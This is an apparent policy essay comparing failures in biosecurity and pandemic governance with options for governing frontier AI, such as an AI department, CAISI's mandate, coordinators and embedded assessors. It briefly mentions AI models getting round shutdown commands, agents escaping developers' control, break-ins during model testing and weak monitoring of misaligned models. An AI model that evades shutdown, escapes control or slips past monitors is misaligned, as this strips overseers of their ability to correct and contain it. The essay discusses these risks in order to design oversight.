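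In May 2026 a jury convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, on 12 counts. According to the Justice Department's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, the counts concerned fraudulent Covid-19 tests and lies to the Food and Drug Administration, and none was for running an unregistered laboratory. By then investigators had found a second site, in a Las Vegas house that Zhu owned. Visitors had reported becoming gravely ill, according to *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026). Zhu had been in custody since October 2023, so the materials had apparently sat in the house for more than two years after his arrest. Many samples had degraded too much to identify.

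The purpose of the laboratories remains unclear. The committee thought the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, were inconsistent with a weapons programme, and Howell accepts that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal. The case is therefore better evidence about how such laboratories are detected than about a plot.

Officials can also overreact to a suspicious laboratory. In February 2026, a landlord in Irvine, California, reported a homemade chemistry laboratory. According to Think Global Health, the FBI and the National Guard spent days investigating what turned out to be a 17-year-old student's research. It attributes both episodes to local responders having nobody trained to assess what they found.

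### The British lead department

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry, concluded that the UK had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. In 2019, many people had believed it was among the best-prepared countries in the world for a pandemic, and an international index had ranked it second, behind the US. The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government had never properly tested it. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers neither applied the strategy nor adapted it, according to the report.

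In the UK, unlike in the US, it was clear that one department, the Department of Health and Social Care, led on pandemics. The Covid inquiry found that this arrangement failed because one department has limited ability to coordinate or direct the others, according to NHS Providers' (2024) summary. A pandemic closes schools, borders and businesses, none of which the health department runs. In the terms used for AI, the department had responsibility without the authority to carry it out. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that "too much was asked" of the department early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

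Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of government. The Cabinet Office would take over preparation for them, check on other departments and escalate problems they did not fix.

Ministers refused the Covid Inquiry's recommendation and agreed only to a larger role for the Cabinet Office alongside the lead department, as Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* describes. There is a reasonable case for keeping the lead department, since a health department knows hospitals and vaccines far better than the Cabinet Office does, and a department that expects someone else to lead may stop preparing. But two bodies now share the job, and each may wait for the other. In March 2026 the UK government reported that it had developed operational plans defining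 roles and decisions for emergencies such as pandemics, which should reduce that risk if departments practise using them.

### The EU's reforms after Covid-19

The EU started the pandemic with less power than the US or UK government, because its member states run their own health systems. In late February 2020, Italy asked other member states for masks through the EU's civil protection scheme, and at first none offered any. France and Germany restricted exports of protective equipment soon afterwards. The Commission could ask countries to share equipment but had no power to redistribute it.

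Within three years the EU had changed much of this. In 2021 the Commission set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department that buys and stockpiles medical supplies, with about €6 billion planned for its first six years. Laws passed in 2022 made member states write preparedness plans and report on them. They also gave the EU's disease control agency a stronger role in assessing those plans and made the EU's medicines agency responsible for monitoring shortages. Ministers can now activate emergency measures for buying and producing supplies in a recognised health emergency.

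This differs from the American and British cases because new tasks came with money and, in most cases, a legal basis. The reforms are incomplete. Member states still decide on lockdowns and hospital care, and the European Court of Auditors warned in 2024 that HERA's work partly overlaps with that of the disease control agency. HERA rests on a Commission decision, so a later Commission could abolish it more easily than an agency with its own statute. In 2024 EU governments also took €1 billion from the health budget for other priorities. No emergency on the scale of Covid-19 has tested the new system.

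### Why known gaps persist

| Failure | Main change afterwards | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters | Registration and background checks for holders of listed agents (2002) | Yes |
| High-containment laboratories | OSTP agreed to periodic assessments, but nobody named a single overseer | The main gap remains |
| Leadership in Covid-19 | White House pandemic office (2022 law) | In law, but with almost no staff by mid-2025 |
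| Reedley | Bills on pathogen sales and laboratory oversight | No sign that any has passed |
| UK lead department | Larger Cabinet Office role, new operational plans | So far, but alongside the old model |
| EU shortages and weak coordination | HERA and the laws of 2022 | Yes, with less money than planned |

**Nobody had to pay for closing the gap.** According to the Office of Rep. Jim Costa, Reedley and Fresno County had to spend $350,000 disposing of the laboratory's contents, without a federal grant, and defend a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed materials. An agency that had paid for the clean-up would have had more reason to prevent the next one. More broadly, each department funded the laboratories it wanted, but none had a budget for assessing their combined risk. Hallett acknowledges that politicians face competing demands and that preparing for a pandemic means spending money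 on something that may never happen.

**Offices and strategies lapsed.** The White House created a directorate for global health security after the West African Ebola epidemic and merged it into another unit in 2018. Officials who defended the merger said the experts kept working on global health security. President Biden restored the directorate in 2021. The UK government abolished its ministerial committee on civil hazards in July 2019, and preparations for leaving the EU without a deal took staff away from pandemic work. An incoming leader could lawfully make any of these choices in a day.

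Biosecurity policies can also miss their deadlines. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that a new policy on dangerous pathogen research be issued within months. Reason (2025) found in September that the deadlines had passed without one, and OSTP approved it only in July 2026. Federal agencies then had another 180 days to write their own guidance.

No one was clearly responsible for receiving warnings. GAO sent its 2009 recommendation to White House staff, who later told it to take further questions to OSTP. According to Defense Daily, GAO also found that seven departments and agencies had main responsibilities for monitoring biological threats, but that no leader had the time, resources and authority to bring the work together. Think Global Health suggests that the Reedley laboratory may have left traces in several databases, such as those on imports, medical fraud and bank transfers, and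 that nobody was in a position to connect them. This is speculative but plausible, because the laboratory's operators dealt with all three systems.

**American rules on risky research mostly apply to federally funded work**, although by Howell's account roughly a quarter of the country's pathogen research happens in the private sector. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a "streetlight effect", in which each programme looks for danger only where its existing tools work. Trump's 2025 order told OSTP to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. But the policy that ASPR published in July 2026 only "strongly encouraged" institutions outside federal funding to adopt similar oversight. According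 to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a statute. The policy does extend oversight slightly, because institutions that take federal money must also report their privately funded dangerous experiments each year.

The U.S. Senate's *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would be the obvious law to pass after Reedley. It would require sellers of certain pathogens to verify who is buying them and why, and to keep an electronic log. A White House official would also choose one federal body to review high-containment laboratories and write national standards, according to congress.wiki (2026). GAO had recommended nearly the same arrangement for oversight 17 years earlier. In February, members of Congress from California and Nevada were still asking for a hearing on the House version.

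### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Inquiries mostly examine failures, so these cases probably make divided responsibility look worse than it is. The cases also do not show that having many agencies is the main problem. In 2020 the US had too many bodies claiming to lead and the UK had one clear leader, but both struggled. The British finding applies most directly to AI because it is about how governments work, whatever the threat. Naming one body as the lead on AI will achieve little if that body cannot get other departments to act.

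The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that many American biosafety rules followed specific incidents. Making rules this way worked tolerably after the 2001 anthrax letters because anthrax was much the same a year later. AI changes faster, with frontier developers releasing new models every few months. A rule written for one generation of models could become irrelevant to the next in the three years the White House took to answer GAO about laboratories.

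Responding to an AI incident can be quicker than responding to a biological one, though. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off worldwide the same day. That isn't possible with a virus or with a model that people have already downloaded.

**Expertise.** The US government had people who could have tested the Reedley samples. The committee pointed to a federal biodefence laboratory in Maryland that the CDC apparently never contacted. The people who know a frontier AI model best usually work for the company that built it, and that company controls access to it. Connecting agencies would therefore solve less of the problem in AI than in biosecurity. AISI's good connections within government did not help it when the White House held up its access to models in September 2026.

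The concentration of frontier AI development in a few companies also makes it easier to regulate. Howell argues that US policymakers have little idea how many unauthorised biological laboratories exist, whereas governments know who the leading AI developers are. A regulator with authority over those companies could cover most frontier models without having to search for unknown developers. This advantage shrinks as open models improve, because anyone with enough computing power can modify and run a capable one.

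The strongest American biosecurity programme works because pathogens are physical material. Inspectors can count vials, check who opens the freezer and order the contents destroyed. A model's weights are a file that can be copied perfectly to another server. Hoarded pathogens can also degrade, as the samples in Las Vegas did, but stolen weights remain usable. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so there is something physical to monitor at that stage, but the same chips also run harmless software.

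A list of banned items is also harder to write for AI. Officials can name anthrax in a regulation, but the danger of a general-purpose model depends on what it can do and who is using it. The idea of registering holders applies better to AI. After 2001 the FBI wanted to know who had anthrax, and investigators looking for an escaped model would want to know who has copies and where they run.

Developers and governments can test an AI model before its release, whereas officials can't examine a natural pandemic before it begins and have to prepare with imaginary ones. This is probably the biggest advantage AI policy has over biosecurity. But the Crimson Contagion exercise shows that even a good test achieves little if nobody has to act on the results, and nobody has to act on the results of CAISI's tests. Tests can also miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model.

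GAO's argument about laboratories also applies to AI testing, which creates risks of its own. When Anthropic reviewed its test runs in 2026, it found break-ins at about one organisation for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company could consider any single test safe, but companies run huge numbers of these tests, and Anthropic is not the only one to have reported breaches. The October 2026 US guidance on such tests is voluntary, as the guidance for high-containment laboratories was when GAO complained about it. No US public body is responsible for adding up the risk across companies.

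## What arrangement would close the gaps?

No single reform would close all the gaps. The most useful combination is probably legal duties on the few companies that build frontier models, a technical body with a legal right to test those models, and an agreed leader for each kind of emergency. A new government department for AI would take much longer to set up and would still have to work with the existing police, health and cyber agencies.

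Most of the detailed proposals are American, because most frontier developers are in the US and Congress has yet to legislate.

| Design | Example | What it would cure | What it would leave or create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI agency | Department of AI in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Missing powers over training and release | New boundaries with health, police and cyber agencies |
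| Stronger technical body | AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI's lack of money and legal footing | No power to act on test results |
| Central coordinator | National Cyber Director, for cyber security | Conflicting instructions from different agencies | Powers that nobody holds |
| Named leader for each type of incident | Contingency plans for AI emergencies | Confusion during a crisis | Everything before the crisis |
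| Duties on developers, with outside assessors | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Missing information and conditions | Reliance on developers' data |

### A single AI agency

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a cabinet department for AI. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would permanently ban "superintelligence". They use the word for AI beyond human ability, whereas the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The act would also pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

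According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting round shutdown commands. This would fill a gap in all three jurisdictions, where no public body has a clear power to stop a training run. The sponsors' main argument is that voluntary promises have failed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises.

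The Department of Homeland Security is the obvious precedent for reorganising the US government around a threat. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put 22 agencies with about 170,000 staff into one department, and most of the agencies moved in March 2003. Parts of the merger made sense. Customs, immigration and agricultural inspectors had worked at the same border crossings for three different departments, and the merger put them under one chief.

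The Department of Homeland Security, created after the 9/11 attacks, did not include the CIA or the FBI, although the best-known failure before the attacks was that the two agencies did not share what they knew about the hijackers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) joined the department, lost its preparedness work to another part of it, and then responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Poor leadership and weak local plans also contributed, but Congress thought the reorganisation had done enough harm that it gave FEMA its preparedness work back a year later. The Government Accountability Office put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003, and some of the department's management problems were still on the list more than twenty years later. Congress did not reorganise its own committees to match the merger, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the department's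 leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

A Department of AI would be mostly new, so it would not have to merge 22 workforces. But it would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay very well, and the pause would continue during hiring. Depending on how officials interpret "fully staffed", senators could prolong the pause by blocking nominees, or a president could end it early by declaring a half-empty department complete.

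The department would also share responsibility for AI risks with other agencies. It could make a developer remove a model's knowledge of pathogens, but others would still inspect laboratories, oversee DNA suppliers and treat the sick. The EU's AI Office already has a single remit over models, and it depends on member states for all three tasks.

The bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that Casar has since floated a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A narrower ban would be easier to pass, but enforcing it would still require inspections inside the companies.

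### A technical body with a legal mandate

CAISI tests models without a statute of its own and on a small budget. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give it a statute and slightly increase its budget. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

| | Money per year | Legal powers over developers |
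|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | About $15 million, of which Congress provided $10 million | None |
| CAISI under the AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million for 2027–2032 | None |
| CAISI under the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million for 2027–2029, plus fees | Would license auditors and receive compulsory incident reports |
| UK's AISI | £66 million | None |

The two bills only authorise the funding, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment that he later withdrew. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

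The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and direct access to the National Security Council. That would make it harder to leave CAISI out of a decision like the Fable 5 order. The director could also choose to publish evaluations. But the bill denies the director any regulatory power, limits the centre to 15 specially paid technical experts, and expires after five years. It names cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and leaves loss of control and persuasion to the director's discretion.

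One clause in the bill could further separate technical expertise from regulatory power. It would bar every government body from using what a developer tells CAISI under the bill to regulate the company's related activities. The purpose is sensible, because developers will share more if the information can't be used against them. But if CAISI learned of a serious flaw this way, an agency with the power to restrict the model might have to establish the flaw from other evidence.

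The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, would go further. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft lost most of its Democratic support over the clause pre-empting state laws, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. None of this has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

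**Should CAISI leave NIST?** NIST has no power to punish anyone, which may be one reason companies give it unreleased models with the safeguards off. If CAISI could impose penalties, companies might volunteer less help, and CAISI would then need a legal right of access to their models.

The argument for leaving Commerce altogether is that the department's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. Some lawmakers have considered the energy, defence or state departments instead, according to Transformer. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 2938, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that did not take part. The Energy Department has nuclear weapons laboratories and powerful computers, so it could test models in secret.

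The history of nuclear regulation supports the worry about conflicting missions, but moving CAISI to the Energy Department could replace one conflict of interest with another. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion was taking priority. The Energy Department inherited much of the promotional work, and it now works with AI companies on supercomputing.

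The UK's AISI has the money but no legal right to access frontier models. A short law could let it test any frontier model on sale in Britain, though ministers fear that AISI would then lose the early access developers now give it voluntarily. The EU's AI Office already has the necessary powers, so it mainly needs more specialists.

### A coordinator at the centre of government

In 2018 the White House abolished the post of cyber security coordinator. Congress replaced it in January 2021 with the National Cyber Director. It established the office by statute and required Senate approval of the director, so that no adviser could abolish the post as easily again. Unlike many White House units, the office has lasted through a change of president.

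The office's 2023 national strategy came with a plan that assigned each task to an agency and set a deadline, which made it easier to see which agencies were late. But GAO found in 2024 that the strategy lacked good measures of results.

The US National Cyber Director reviews agencies' cyber budgets and advises the president, but cannot give agencies orders. In 2023 the director's office asked companies about overlapping cyber rules, and many replied that compliance was taking money and staff away from security. The office could not make independent regulators align their rules, so in 2024 it asked Congress for a law to require it. A bill that would have done so lapsed at the end of that Congress.

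Frequent changes of director made the job harder. The post has had no confirmed holder for nearly two of its first six years, and an acting director has filled it again since November 2026.

A similar director for AI could have spotted in June that the Commerce Department was about to cut off the infrastructure operators CISA was supposed to help. The Super Intelligence Force could do this too, though it has no statute to protect it from the next president. The UK is trying a version of this by moving AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. But a coordinator can only organize the use of powers that other bodies have, so it could not halt a training run if no agency had the power to do so.

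Coordinators also serve whoever appoints them, and other governments may not like the results. In September, a White House request from the National Cyber Director's office kept new American models from AISI, although no law backed the request. A coordinator can therefore have more influence than its legal powers suggest.

### A named leader for each type of incident

The easiest reform would be to decide in advance who takes charge in an AI emergency. Egan and colleagues at CNAS proposed contingency plans for particular AI scenarios. A US president could add AI control incidents to PPD-41, the directive on cyber emergencies, without asking Congress.

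Oil spills show how this can work. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Congress gave the president clear power to direct the response to a large spill. Under the national plan, the Coast Guard leads at sea and on the coast, and the Environmental Protection Agency leads inland. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, the Coast Guard led the response and could give BP orders, but BP had the equipment and most of the information. In the first days, officials estimated the leak at 1,000 barrels a day and then 5,000, but the true figure was closer to 60,000.

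In an AI emergency, too, the official in charge could easily have to ask the developer what is happening. Deciding who leads by where the harm occurs is also simpler than deciding by its cause, which may take days to establish. A sensible rule would be that whoever is already leading the response for the victims keeps that job if the cause turns out to be an AI agent, while a second official, named in advance, deals with the developer and the companies hosting the agent.

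That second official would need legal powers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill from July 2026, which followed the breach at Hugging Face and would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Without such powers, the official would be responsible but unable to direct others, as the UK's health department was during Covid-19. Naming a leader also does not address training, release, or the period before anyone notices an escape.

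### Duties on developers and outside assessors

Legal duties on companies still apply if the government renames or reorganises the agency in charge, as both the US and the UK have done with their AI bodies since the start of 2025. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They would also have to report serious incidents to CAISI and hire a licensed auditor, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

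In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others turned the audit and reporting duties into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that version with two rival bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

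| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

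The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would also let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues reasonably consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

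Auditors have a conflict of interest, because the developer usually pays them. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would similarly let CAISI revoke an auditor's licence for a serious lack of independence. But it would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, which removes one reason for them to be careful. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MITRE for the government's classified tests, because they do not depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities.

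Some companies have given outside assessors access without a law requiring it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

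Access of this kind has already produced information that outsiders could not have found. In its October review of an Anthropic risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. But this access has limits. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research a few weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from government officials cleared to read it.

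The comparison with bank examiners also leaves out the examiners' legal powers. METR can publish a warning but cannot order anything. Even legal powers do not guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 outstanding warnings from the Federal Reserve's supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls for a law requiring independent monitors at every such company. The administration is also moving towards outside checks. The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but it has no statutory power to enforce the deadline.

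Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put forward a wider plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require:

- risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators inside frontier companies
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

He opposes a general pause. His plan would cover the training stage, which most other proposals barely address. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other companies would continue. If that is roughly right, rules on training will achieve little unless they bind all the leading developers.

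### When is overlap worth keeping?

Reformers often treat overlap as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau disagreed in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), in which he borrowed from engineering to argue that duplication can make government more reliable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every part of an organisation sometimes fails, however good its staff.
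2. If the parts form a chain, with each depending on the one before, a single failure can stop the whole.
3. If several parts can do the same job and they fail independently, the whole fails only when all of them fail at once.
4. A government can therefore build a reliable system from unreliable parts, and a reformer who removes every duplicate makes the system fragile.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. A warning about a biological plot might have to go from a developer to the FBI and then to a health agency, and it is useless if any of them fails to act on it.

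The third step needs more care because testing bodies can fail for the same reason. Suppose each body misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. If the bodies fail independently, two will both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each body's misses have a shared cause, such as incomplete records from the developer, all the bodies fail together in 10% of cases, and extra testers help only in the other 90%.

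| Number of bodies testing | Chance that all miss it, if they fail independently | Chance that all miss it, if half of each body's misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. With a shared cause, the second tester helps somewhat and the third hardly at all.

Landau knew that his argument required independence, and AI testing has little of it. CAISI and AISI both examine what the developer chooses to give them. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect two leading companies at once. Bodies with different skills can catch different things, and AISI found vulnerabilities that do not appear to have come from CAISI. But adding a new source of information would usually help more than adding another tester that relies on the same source. Cloud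 providers, DNA suppliers and the victims of break-ins all see things that a developer may not. Victims do not reliably notice break-ins, though. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but two of Anthropic's three victims did not.

The fourth step holds only if one body's warning is enough to prompt action. If several agencies must each approve a release, every extra agency adds a chance of blocking a safe model. Three agencies that each wrongly object to 5% of safe models would together block about 14%, if their errors are independent. People may also work less hard when they think someone else is checking, as Scott Sagan argued about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004).

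Governments should have several bodies looking for danger, with different sources of information, and one body deciding what to do about it. The US currently has few independent sources of information and many people competing to make the decision.

### Would new powers slow innovation or invite abuse?

Opponents of new powers to regulate AI have a strong case against an outright ban. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), replied to Sanders and Casar that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. If a ban delayed a treatment, the people it would have helped would be easy to overlook because nobody could identify them.

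The case against testing and reporting duties, which would fall on a handful of rich companies, is weaker. *Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt, 2024) argues that laboratory tests cannot prove a model free of risk, and that laws should address harmful conduct instead of models. The paper is right about the tests, but under the main bills developers would have to reduce and disclose risk, not prove that there is none. Laws on conduct also have little effect on an escaped agent, since there may be nobody to punish.

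Mittelsteadt would rather improve existing agencies than create new ones. He proposes an official map of which agency regulates which use of AI, so that Congress can see the gaps and overlaps. The map would be cheap and useful, but past attempts are discouraging. Only 12% of agencies complied with a 2020 order to produce plans identifying their AI powers, partly because the order put nobody in charge of carrying it out.

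David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can, and a company that helps to write a test is likely to do well on it. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful developer, so it could gain from rules that reward care. But the plan would cause the longest delays for the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and revenue thresholds can exempt small firms. Congress could further reduce the risk of capture by having people with no financial interest in the companies write the tests.

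Abuse by officials is a more serious worry. Reason objects that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The sponsors themselves say that today's frontier models already have some of the listed traits, so an official could use the ban against almost any developer. After the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", it is easy to imagine officials using a licence to punish critics.

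The best reply is that the government already has this kind of power and uses it with few rules. The Fable 5 order came without specific reasons, a hearing or published standards. A statute could require all three. It could also let an official halt a release for a few weeks at most, and require the government to get a court's approval for any extension. Judges would often have to rely on the government's experts, but the developer could present its own evidence.

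A law would also make the power harder to challenge in court. A developer that received another export-control letter today would have a good chance of defeating it, but a much worse chance if Congress had clearly granted the power. People who distrust the current administration therefore have some reason to prefer the existing power, which is weak and legally doubtful. But a more careful administration would then have only that weak power to use against a model that really was dangerous.
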